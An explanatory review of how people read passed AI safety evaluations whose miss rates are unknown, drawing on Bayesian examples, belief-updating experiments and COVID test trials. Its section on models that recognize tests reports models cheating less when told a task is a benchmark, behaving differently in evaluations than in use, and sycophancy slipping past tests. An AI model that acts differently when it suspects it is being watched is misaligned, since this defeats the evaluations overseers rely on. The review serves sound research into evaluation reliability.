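# How decision makers read passed AI safety tests whose reliability is unknown

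## What a passed test shows when its error rates are unknown

Developers usually test a new AI model for danger before they release it. They check, for example, whether the model can break into computer systems, help a novice make a biological weapon, or get around the people who are supposed to control it. Government institutes and outside firms run similar tests. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when making highly consequential release decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed.

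AI safety tests often find nothing wrong. How much that should reassure people depends on how often the test would catch the danger if it were there, and for most AI tests nobody has measured this. Readers therefore have to guess, and may end up more or less reassured than the test warrants. Medicine has a longer record with this problem, since doctors and patients also have to interpret tests that come back clear.

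### Terms and the rule for updating

A *pass* is a test result that indicates no danger, and a *flag* is one that indicates danger. Doctors call these negative and positive results. The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous cases that pass, or one minus the sensitivity. The *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that pass. To measure any of these rates, researchers need cases whose true state they know by some other means. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual method, a two-by-two table that compares the test's results with those of a reference standard, which is a separate way of determining who has the disease.

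A decision maker wants a different number, the probability of danger now that the test has come back clear. This depends on the *prior*, the probability of danger before the test. The probability afterwards is the *posterior*, and after a pass it is also the *residual risk*. Bayes' rule connects them most simply in odds, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9):

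posterior odds of danger = prior odds of danger × (miss rate ÷ specificity)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio of a pass*, which medical texts call the negative likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 0.1, a pass cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of their previous value. A test that passes everything has a miss rate and a specificity of 100%, so its ratio is 1 and a pass gives no information. For a reasonably specific test, the ratio depends almost entirely on the miss rate. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% shrinks the ratio by about a tenth, while raising the miss rate from 10% to 40% quadruples it.

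*Overreading* a pass means lowering one's estimate of danger by more than the test's error rates justify, and *underreading* means lowering it by less. Both definitions need some care when a test has *unknown reliability*, meaning that nobody has measured its sensitivity or specificity for the danger in question.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test are dangerous, and that the test has a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity that is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are harmless, and about 855 of those would pass the test once. Of the 100 dangerous models, about 10 would pass if the sensitivity is 90%, and about 70 would pass if it is 30%.

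| Sensitivity | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 90% or 30%, equally likely | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

The bottom row is the right answer for a reader who does not know which sensitivity holds. That reader uses the average sensitivity of 60%, which gives a miss rate of 40%, and multiplies prior odds of 1 to 9 by 0.40/0.95. The resulting odds are equivalent to a probability of 4.5%. A reader who assumes a sensitivity of 90% gets 1.2%, a little over a quarter of the correct figure, and so treats the pass as stronger evidence than it is, while one who assumes 30% treats it as weaker than it is. Even if the sensitivity later turns out to be 90%, 4.5% was the correct estimate given what anyone knew at the time.

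The correct figure is slightly higher than the midpoint between 1.2% and 7.6%, because an insensitive test produces more passes. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the test is insensitive, and it raises the probability of 30% sensitivity from 50% to about 52%.

That small shift becomes important when the same model takes the same test again, because the test's sensitivity is the same in both runs. If it is 90%, a dangerous model passes twice with probability 0.01, and if it is 30%, with probability 0.49. The average is 0.25, which is higher than the 0.16 obtained by squaring the 0.4 probability of passing once. A harmless model passes twice with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so two passes leave a 3.0% probability that the model is dangerous. Using 0.16 instead would give 1.9%. After three passes, the correct figure is 2.2%, while cubing 0.4 would lead to 0.8%. The ratio between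 the two results keeps growing with each further pass.

Repeated passes are even weaker evidence when less is known about the test's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, a dangerous model passes *n* times in a row with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so one dangerous model in ten would pass nine times in a row. Using the average miss rate of one half for every run would instead give one in 512. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent for a given sensitivity. If a dangerous model passes because the test lacks the task that would expose it, repeating the test adds no evidence.

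### Four mistakes that look alike

People can be too reassured by a passed test for several reasons, and an observer who sees only their final judgement cannot tell which reasons apply.

One mistake is about the test itself. A reader can assume too low a miss rate, as the one who reached 1.2% in the example did. An experiment that tells its subjects the exact miss rate cannot show how common this mistake is, because those subjects don't have to assume a rate.

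Someone can also judge the test's reliability correctly and still misread a pass by ignoring the prior. In the example, a pass on the average test lowers a 10% probability of danger to 4.5%, but a 50% probability only to 30%. An evaluator who learned from years of testing weak models that a pass means "almost certainly harmless" will read too much into a pass by a far stronger model if they assume the same thing. Ignoring the prior can also make people too fearful. For example, they may hear that the test misses 40% of dangerous models and conclude that a model that passed has a 40% chance of being dangerous.

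Readers can also stretch a result beyond what was tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the typical case, in which evaluators assess a system under restricted access and its owners later connect it to more powerful tools or offer it to different users. A change in wording alone can matter. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that found a gap of 24 percentage points on a scale of sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased otherwise. In the example, suppose half of the dangerous models are dangerous only with tools that the test left out. The test can't distinguish these from harmless models, so 95% of them pass. The miss rate for all dangerous models rises from 40% to 67.5%, and the probability of danger after a pass rises from 4.5% to 7.3%. A reader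 who stays at 4.5% may have every number about the test right and still be answering a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous once it has those tools.

The 1.9% figure above comes from wrongly treating related passes as independent. Passes can be related even when no test is repeated. If five different hacking tests all give the model the same inadequate tools, a model that passes one of them because of those tools will probably pass the rest.

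The mistakes also compound. A reader who assumes 90% sensitivity and treats two passes as independent puts the chance of danger at 0.12%, when the correct figure is 3.0%, about 24 times as high.

### Judging the danger and deciding what to do

Decision makers can read a passed test correctly and still decide badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three failures: a capability may go undetected, people may misunderstand its significance, or they may understand the results and override them for other reasons. In the third case, a company might correctly put the danger at 4.5% after a pass and still release the model because a competitor is about to release one.

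A misreading does not always change the decision. Suppose a company releases only models whose probability of danger is below 2%. A reader who puts the probability at 1.2% after the pass would release the model, while one who puts it at 4.5% would hold it back, so the misreading changes the decision. The loss this can cause depends on the stakes on each side. If the company's limit were 20%, it would have released the model without any test, and the same misreading would not affect the decision. Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to belief. A company may release a model after a pass without having overread the result, or add safeguards despite having misread it.

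### Why nobody knows the miss rates of AI tests

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as exploiting flaws in a piece of software, and the model passes the safety test if it scores below a threshold. Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do, for instance whether it heeds a warning in the middle of a task.

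*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that capability evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. When a model exploits a flaw, evaluators know it can do so, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts, better tools, more attempts or further training. Evaluators have no principled method for telling when they have drawn out everything a model can do.

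This argument implies that nobody can vouch for a low miss rate. A pass still has some value, since even the 30% test in the example lowered the probability of danger from 10% to 7.6%. Barnett and Thiergart also describe when a pass could be strong evidence. If the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than any attacker at drawing out the dangerous ability, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard, and the advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They see no comparable standard for a model acting autonomously against its developers' intentions, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

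Drawing out a model's full ability during a test is called *elicitation*, and test results can depend heavily on it. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator with a threshold of 50% would have passed the model with the first set-up and flagged it with the second. The people who got 5% could not tell from that result that 71% was possible, and although GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, testers of newer models face the same difficulty.

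Better elicitation would lower the miss rate, but measuring that rate requires a set of models known to be dangerous. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, shows what evaluators can do when they have real cases and an independent judgement of them. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 real conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm to which the chatbot had not responded with crisis resources. When reviewers find no misses in *n* cases, the rule of three, a standard approximation, puts the true rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which here is 0.5% of all conversations. To show in the same way that a dangerous capability evaluation misses fewer than 10% of dangerous models, evaluators would need about 30 models known to be dangerous, and the evaluation would have to flag every one.

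No such collection exists for the gravest dangers, and some of the experiments that would confirm a case are too dangerous to run. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing for some dangerous capabilities might mean prompting a model to carry out parts of weapons development. Researchers have a partial substitute in "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists earlier work of this kind on deceptive behaviour and hidden objectives. Researchers can measure how often a test finds these planted flaws, but that rate applies to natural flaws only if the two are about equally hard to find.

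Incidents after release confirm that tests missed some faults. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch excessive sycophancy in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. Such incidents are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because they don't show how many comparable faults the tests caught, or how many passed and have yet to surface. The report states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

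The tasks are a further source of doubt because they usually stand in for the danger, as when a quiz on laboratory procedure replaces an attempt to make a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that many tests examine the model alone with a fixed set of prompts, whereas the harm would come from a person and a model working together over many exchanges. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) explains that a representative sample of tasks is enough to estimate a system's average performance, but safety concerns its worst behaviour, which may occur only in rare cases that the sample misses. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

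### Models that recognize tests

Another difficulty, which has grown quickly since 2025, is that models can tell tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

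*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognizing a test and behaving differently because of it vary independently. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and *SayDo* reports no systematic influence on outcomes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, found a clearer effect by intervening. At the start of a task on which models tend to cheat, peralice added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's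 Claude Fable 5.2 dropped from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, dropped only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

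This may reconcile the findings, since peralice's added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of diligence may continue despite the warning. In one *SayDo* episode, the model's reasoning noted that the scene was a simulated test and guessed that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid, and the model poured it. Recognizing tests would then raise the miss rate when models guess that the test measures safety, and lower it, but with more false flags, when they guess something else.

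Estimates of how much evaluation awareness changes a particular model's behaviour are usually missing too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. It objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the resulting change in behaviour. According to Casper and colleagues, when the evaluation firm Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that the firm concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence for or against alignment.

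## Laboratory experiments on weak and uncertain evidence

An experimenter who invents a test knows its error rates, and can calculate exactly how far a result should change someone's mind. In the standard design, which dates from the 1960s, a computer secretly picks one of two card decks with equal probability and shows the participant one card from it. Suppose one deck is 60% diamonds and 40% spades, and the other is 40% diamonds and 60% spades. A participant who sees a diamond should put the chance that it came from the first deck at 60%, and the experimenter compares their answer with that figure. The decks stand for a dangerous and a harmless model, and the card stands for a test result. The *accuracy* of a signal like this card is the chance that it points to the right deck, and its sensitivity and specificity both equal that accuracy.

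People in these experiments usually change their minds too little. Benjamin (2019), whose survey lists over 500 experimental treatments from 21 papers, calls this "by far the dominant direction of bias". If the same held for AI tests, readers would tend to stay more worried after a pass than they should be. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that when the surveyed experiments showed people a single card or ball, its accuracy was never below 60%. The finding might therefore hold only for fairly good evidence.

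### Weak signals and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues ran the card experiment online with 500 people in March 2021, using 16 signal strengths with accuracies from 50.5% to about 95%. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so participants could easily see which deck a card favoured but had trouble working out by how much. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of $100 or $10, and better answers raised their chance of getting $100.

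Almost everyone adjusted their beliefs in the right direction. When signals were more than about two-thirds accurate, people adjusted too little, as in the older studies. They adjusted too much when accuracy was below 60%, and treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that the change from adjusting too much to adjusting too little occurs at 64% accuracy.

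They describe the pattern with a formula. The strength *S* of a signal is the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so a worthless signal has a strength of zero. Participants responded on average as if the strength were

perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76

For a Bayesian, both numbers would be 1. Because the exponent is below 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. On this curve, participants answer about 56% for a card that is 55% accurate, and only 83% for one that is 90% accurate.

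The proposed explanation is that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would treat every signal as moderately strong, and so would overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Someone with a rough idea makes the same errors to a lesser degree. The differences between participants fit this account. Participants who got all three questions right on a test of reflective thinking overweighted weak signals less than those who got none right, and participants improved over the twelve rounds. Those whose answers were more erratic made larger errors in both directions.

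The pattern also held under several changes to the experiment, including when the prior was a quarter or a third instead of a half. Augenblick and colleagues then asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after a shot, and compared the answers with a statistical estimate. A basket is much stronger evidence about the result in the fourth quarter than in the first. The fans overreacted early in the game and underreacted late, switching in the third quarter. *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, by Ba, Bohren and Imas, adds a model of limited attention to the same basic idea. According to Augenblick and colleagues, the experiment in that paper confirmed many of the patterns in the card study.

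A pass also has a strength as evidence, so the formula applies to the worked example, in which 10% of models are dangerous and the test has a specificity of 95%. The last column shows the estimate a reader would reach by responding to a known sensitivity as the card players did.

| Sensitivity | Correct probability of danger after a pass | Probability on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
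| 60% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Readers would overread a pass from a test that catches less than about 47% of dangerous models, and underread a pass from a better test. The overreading is small, because doubling the strength of a very weak signal still leaves it weak. The reader's estimate of the odds of danger is never more than about 6% below the correct figure. The underreading is far larger for a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, where it nearly doubles the estimated danger. If AI tests are weak and readers know how weak, this experiment gives little reason to expect serious overreading of any single pass.

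This error could compound over many passes. A reader who overread ten independent passes by 6% each would end with odds of danger a little over half the correct figure. However, Augenblick and colleagues found that people gave three cards shown at once less weight than a single card that justified the same conclusion. A reader who gets ten results in one report may therefore overread them less than one who learns of them one at a time.

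Misjudging the strength of evidence also affected what people bought. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy up to three cards before seeing any of them, at $0.50 for one, $1.50 for two and $3 for three. A card with an accuracy below 57% was worth less than it cost, yet most people bought at least one at 55%, and even at 52.5%. At 73% the best choice was to buy all three, but 81% of participants bought fewer. Curiosity could explain some of the overbuying, and a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale could explain some of both the overbuying and the underbuying. That habit can't explain everything, because at 73% more people bought none or one than bought two or three. A company that chose its safety tests this way would buy too many weak ones and too few good ones.

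### Signals of uncertain accuracy

In the experiments so far, participants could in principle work out the accuracy from the numbers on the screen, which nobody can do for most AI tests. A smaller part of the card experiment came closer to this situation. The card's accuracy was equally likely to be 50.5% or 80.7%, and participants did not know which. The correct answer was 65.6%, the average of the two. This is close to the crossover, so the formula for known accuracies predicts almost no error. Augenblick and colleagues report an average answer of 62.0%. When the weaker possibility pointed very slightly the wrong way, the average was 60.9%, although the correct answer was the same.

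These answers are consistent with people working out a response to each possible accuracy and then averaging the responses, which would give 63.6% and 62.8%. The shortfalls are in the opposite direction from overreading, but the evidence is thin because the standard errors reported in the paper, at more than five percentage points, are larger than the shortfalls.

Liang (2025) made this the main question of an experiment in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*. Participants received information from a source whose accuracy might be high or low. According to the standard theory, they should have treated it like a source of medium accuracy, just as the reader in the worked example should use the average sensitivity. They reacted less than the theory predicts, especially to good news. Liang measured beliefs by asking what sure sum of money participants considered as good as a given bet,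 so the answers reflect how people feel about the uncertainty as well as what they believe. Liang's explanation is that people are insensitive to differences in accuracy when the accuracy is uncertain, and that they also dislike this uncertainty, which makes them pessimistic.

In the 2020 thesis that first reported the work, Liang found no correlation between avoiding bets with unknown odds and discounting sources of unknown accuracy. An official who is cautious about unknown odds is therefore not necessarily cautious about an unproven test.

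Liang also looked for the pattern in the stock market, where share prices move in response to analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Prices reacted less to analysts with no past forecasts, whose accuracy is unknown, again especially when the news was good. This extends the result beyond small laboratory payments, but it is harder to interpret. A weaker reaction is a mistake only if new analysts are as accurate on average as the benchmark assumes, and outside the laboratory no experimenter sets their accuracy.

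Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, gave some participants a signal with two possible accuracies and no odds for either. Participants bet $20 on the colour of a ball from an urn that held either nine red balls and one black or the reverse, with equal probability. Before betting again, they learned the colour of a ball from a second urn, which contained the same ten balls and some extra ones, half of them red and half black. For one group there were ten extra balls, which made the signal 70% accurate. For the other group there were either none or 90, which made it 90% or 54% accurate, and the instructions didn't say how likely each was.

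Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed the 129 whose answers were consistent. They tested for Bayesian updating by checking whether the value each person put on a bet before the signal equalled the average of their values after good news and after bad news. This held approximately for 50% of participants with the known signal and 32% with the ambiguous one. Most of the difference came from people who valued the bet less, on average, after an ambiguous signal.

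Compared with a benchmark that gives the two versions of the urn equal chances, most people in the ambiguous group reacted too little to good news, and nearly everyone reacted too little to bad news. This does not match Liang's finding that people discount good news the most. Many participants also valued the bet at less than an even chance before receiving any news, which makes their low values after good news easier to explain but high values after bad news harder to explain.

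It is also unclear what counts as a mistake in these experiments. Epstein and Halevy point out that someone who thinks the larger urn is more likely should react weakly to both kinds of news, and nothing in the instructions made that belief wrong. Similarly, with many AI tests, someone who gives a pass little weight because they suspect the test is poor may be underreacting only by the standard of someone who trusts the test more.

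Studies of investors and analysts support Liang on good and bad news but disagree about whether people overreact or underreact overall. In *Information ambiguity*, Bao, Duffy and Zhu ran experimental asset markets in which traders received ambiguous signals, and found that they overreacted to bad news and underreacted to good news. An ambiguity-averse trader, who dislikes unknown odds, treats the source as more accurate when the signal is bad and less accurate when it is good. *Heterogeneous Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (2024) applies a similar model to professional analysts who receive guidance from company managers. The analysts overreacted to this guidance, whose quality was uncertain, and did so more strongly when it was worse than expected. Liang instead found underreaction to information of uncertain quality. The two studies use different benchmarks, and the analysts were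 predicting future earnings, a kind of task that tends to produce overreaction.

### Which prediction fits a passed AI test

The two lines of research are compatible because Augenblick and colleagues vary how strong a signal is, while Liang varies whether people know how strong it is. A test can be both weak and of unknown accuracy, in which case people's tendency to exaggerate weak signals and their tendency to discount uncertain ones work against each other. In the card experiment, the discount for uncertainty reduced the odds by 13 to 17% compared with what the formula predicts, more than the 6% by which people can exaggerate a weak signal. The margins on those answers are uncertain, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that readers who are aware of the uncertainty would on balance give a pass too little weight.

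How readers interpret a passed test therefore depends largely on whether they notice that its reliability is uncertain. In the experiments on uncertain accuracy, participants read in the instructions that the source might be good or bad. A summary of an AI evaluation may say only that the model stayed below a threshold, and a reader who never thinks about the test's sensitivity will see no reason to discount the result.

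Older experiments suggest that people neglect such background facts even when they have them. Griffin and Tversky (1992), as Augenblick and colleagues summarize them, found that people respond too little to the credence of evidence (how much it deserves to be believed, for instance because the sample is large) compared with its strength (how extreme it looks). If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but nobody knows which, then three heads in three throws and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence that the side is heads, because each has three more heads than tails. A person who neglects credence finds the three straight heads more convincing. Similarly, a model that fails all five of its hacking tasks may look safer than one that fails 190 out of 200, even if the second result is much better evidence.

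Massey and Wu (2005) found that people react too much to a signal and too little to the system that produces it. When an AI passes a safety test, the signal is that no danger was found, and the system includes the tasks, the tools and the effort put into elicitation. If a reader gives every pass the same weight, the size and direction of the error depend on that weight. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start from the signal strength they have learned to expect and adjust only partly for the features of the case. If so, an official used to accurate laboratory tests would start high and could overread a weak AI test by much more than the card players overread weak cards. People who ignore several features at once may also not follow the simple pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones.

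People who notice uncertainty may still fail to act on it. In *Model Uncertainty*, Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) asked people to value fictitious companies when one of two formulas was correct and a hint identified the right one 65% of the time. Some participants saw the result of each formula and only had to combine them. Others had to do the calculations themselves, and they acted as if the more likely formula were certainly right, even though they said it might be wrong when asked directly. They were also more confident in their valuations than the participants with the easier task.

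Evaluation reports are complicated too, and their readers may simplify in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 65% chance that the test in the worked example has a sensitivity of 90%, and a 35% chance that its sensitivity is 30%. The probability of danger after a pass should then be 3.5%. A reader who behaved like Musolff and Zimmermann's participants would act on 1.2%, while agreeing that the test might be poor. If the reader instead gave the lower sensitivity the 65% chance, they would overestimate the danger, acting on 7.6% when the correct figure was 5.4%. Neglecting the uncertainty therefore leads people to overread a pass only when they start with a favourable view of the test.

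Some readers distrust the error rates they are given. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show mathematically how a perfectly Bayesian reader can appear to underreact to a test result. The reader gives some weight to the stated error rates and the rest to a suspicion about how the test really works. Suppose a developer states a sensitivity of 90%, and a reader gives this figure 80% weight and the other 20% to the suspicion that the test passes everything. For that reader, the miss rate is 28% instead of 10%, and the probability of danger after a pass is 3.1% instead of 1.2%. Such doubts seem common. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they did not fully trust the description of their information.

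A pass is good news for a company that hopes to release a model and for a member of the public who fears it, but it may be bad news for a rival company or an evaluator who hopes to demonstrate a danger. Liang's result implies that the first two would discount a pass from an unproven test more heavily than a flag from the same test. However, Epstein and Halevy found the weakest reactions to bad news, so this part of the prediction is the least secure.

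How people read a passed test may also depend on what they ask about the model. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), Fan, Liang and Peng gave participants the same signals and asked about both the current state and future outcomes. People underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they revised their forecasts, largely because they used different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. A technical reviewer inferring whether a model has a dangerous capability might therefore underreact to a passed test, while an insurer forecasting whether the model will cause an accident next year might overreact to the same result.

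### What cards and urns leave out

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is their small payments, since people might think harder if more money were at stake. Augenblick and colleagues checked this with betting and financial markets, using over 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probability at a given moment in such data, so they used the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as the remaining uncertainty falls. Beliefs that swing back and forth without reducing uncertainty therefore suggest overreaction. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was less informative. In the options market, they moved too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks. Large stakes evidently do not remove the pattern. However, a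 market price reflects many traders, who learn the outcome within months, whereas an AI developer may never find out whether a model that passed was dangerous.

The setting of the task could matter more than the money. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) compared judgements about an urn with judgements about a story and found overreaction in both, although most urn experiments find underreaction. Participants whose answers best fitted ordinary Bayesian updating with an adjustable intensity reacted about 2.1 times as strongly as they should have to the urn and 3.3 times as strongly to the story. The story made no difference in a second group, whose answers fitted a different updating rule. An account of how experts tried for weeks to make a model misbehave and failed is closer to a story than to a ball drawn from an urn. If it has the same effect, the small errors on the fitted curve underestimate how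 far people overread a pass.

The probabilities also differ from those in AI safety. Augenblick and colleagues used priors between a quarter and a half, but the prior for a catastrophic capability might be 1% or lower, or people might disagree about it. Their formula comes from symmetric signals, where a card of either suit is equally strong evidence. A safety test may give strong evidence when a model fails and weak evidence when the model passes. When they tried asymmetric signals, the exponent fell from 0.76 to between 0.54 and 0.60, so people distinguished even less between strong and weak evidence.

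In the card and urn experiments, no one chooses which card to show. A developer who reports a pass may have chosen the test, and often wants readers to believe the result so that it can release the model. Readers might distrust the pass for that reason, or accept it eagerly because they share the developer's hopes, but the experiments measure neither response. They also show participants the two possible accuracies, whereas the reader of an AI evaluation has to think of the possibility that the test is poor and then guess how poor. Experiments that describe a medical test to members of the public are closer to the reader's situation, because some of them leave out the error rates.

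## Randomized trials of how the public reads a negative medical test

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people had to interpret negative tests themselves, and few knew how often the tests missed an infection. Researchers ran online trials that gave members of the public an imaginary test result and randomly varied the accompanying text. Most participants saw only a few sentences of explanation, without the test's error rates. Because the results were imaginary, the trials measure what people believe and intend to do, not what they do after a real result.

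### The average reader was too cautious

Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2021), in *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, surveyed 1,744 UK adults in the autumn of 2020. They read about John, whose doctor thought, from his symptoms alone, that he had a 50% chance of having COVID-19. John then took a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genes in a swab. Half of the participants learned that the result was negative and half that it was positive, and all estimated the chance that John had the virus.

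The correct answer depends on how well PCR tests work outside the laboratory. Recchia and colleagues used a published guide to interpreting COVID-19 tests. In that guide, the chance of infection is about 24% after a negative result and 93% after a positive one. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 95%.

The mean estimate was 38% after a negative result and 73% after a positive one, so the average participant gave both results too little weight. An answer of 38% would be correct for a test that caught only about 40% of infections. Participants were also more cautious than the card players. Someone who knew the test's error rates and responded to them as the card players did would answer about 27% after a negative result. This extra caution fits Liang's finding that people discount a source whose accuracy they don't know, although some participants may have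 doubted the doctor's estimate.

The researchers had originally predicted the opposite, that readers of the UK's official text would put John's chance of infection too low. They registered this hypothesis for a pilot with 1,657 people, which is also reported in the trial's preprint, *How do the public interpret COVID-19 swab test results?* (2020). In the pilot, readers of the official text gave an average of 39% after a negative result. The groups given other texts or no text had averages from 37% to 42%.

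Some of this apparent caution may have been ignorance, because people often answer 50% when they mean "I don't know". In the main trial, 443 participants, or about a quarter, gave an answer between 48% and 52%. But 50% was also John's prior, so someone who thought the test was worthless would give the same answer. Ignorance cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all 443 had been in the group that saw a negative result, the rest of that group would have averaged about 26%, still slightly above the benchmark. When Recchia and colleagues left out only those who answered near 50% and had little confidence in their answer, the average fell by about one point. They warn against comparing the averages too closely with the benchmark, since the true accuracy of the tests is uncertain.

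Participants also seemed to know that a negative result is less reliable than a positive one. They rated the evidence behind it lower (4.8 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale) and were less confident in their estimates. The reliability of COVID-19 tests was in the news at the time, so people who saw no explanation could draw on what they had heard. Someone reading about an unfamiliar AI evaluation may have no such knowledge to make them cautious.

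### False certainty in a minority

The mean of 38% poorly describes what individual participants thought. The median after a negative result was 50%, so at least half of the participants put John's chance of infection at 50% or more. The lower half must have averaged 27% or less, and some answered exactly 0%.

The number of people who felt certain depended on what they had read. One group saw only the result, and three others each also read an official web page from September 2020. The page from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) did not mention that results could be wrong. The US page said that a person who tested negative "probably" was not infected at the time. New Zealand's page included a paragraph on why tests miss infections, for example because the swab was taken too early or too late. A fifth group read the UK page with a similar paragraph that the researchers had added.

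| Text shown with the result | Answered exactly 0% or 100% (negative and positive results together) | Completely disagreed that John should isolate after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| UK | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| US | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| New Zealand | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| UK with added paragraph | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Certain answers were more common with the UK page than with any other text or no text. The differences between the texts were also statistically significant for answers of 0% after a negative result alone. Recchia and colleagues nevertheless found no effect of the texts on the average estimate, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed these differences.

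The last column concerns what John should do. The UK page advised people who felt unwell to stay at home, but readers could easily miss this because it was in a list of conditions under the statement that people with a negative result did not need to isolate. The researchers' version made the advice more prominent and explained how a test can miss an infection, yet 8.9% of its readers completely rejected isolation, close to the 11.0% among people who had read nothing. Only the New Zealand page clearly did better than no text, but its readers found it the hardest to understand and were less confident in their estimates than readers of the UK page. The researchers had not planned these comparisons of extreme answers, which makes them weaker evidence than the comparison of averages. In 2021 the NHS changed its wording to acknowledge some uncertainty.

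False certainty was much more common in a trial that asked people to choose between statements. In *Impact of residual risk messaging to reduce false reassurance following test-negative results*, Batteux, Bonfield and colleagues (2022) asked 1,200 UK adults in March 2021 to imagine that they had taken a lateral flow test, a rapid test for the virus's proteins, in a local programme for people without symptoms. Participants read one of four messages about their negative result, then picked the statement that best described their situation. The correct choice was "I am most likely not infectious".

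| Message | Chose "not infectious" | Chose "most likely not infectious" |
|---|---|---|
| The result alone | 45% | 54% |
| Existing NHS message: adds that the person was likely not infectious | 28% | 71% |
| Adds that there is still a chance of being infectious | 10% | 89% |
| Adds an infographic with numbers | 8% | 91% |

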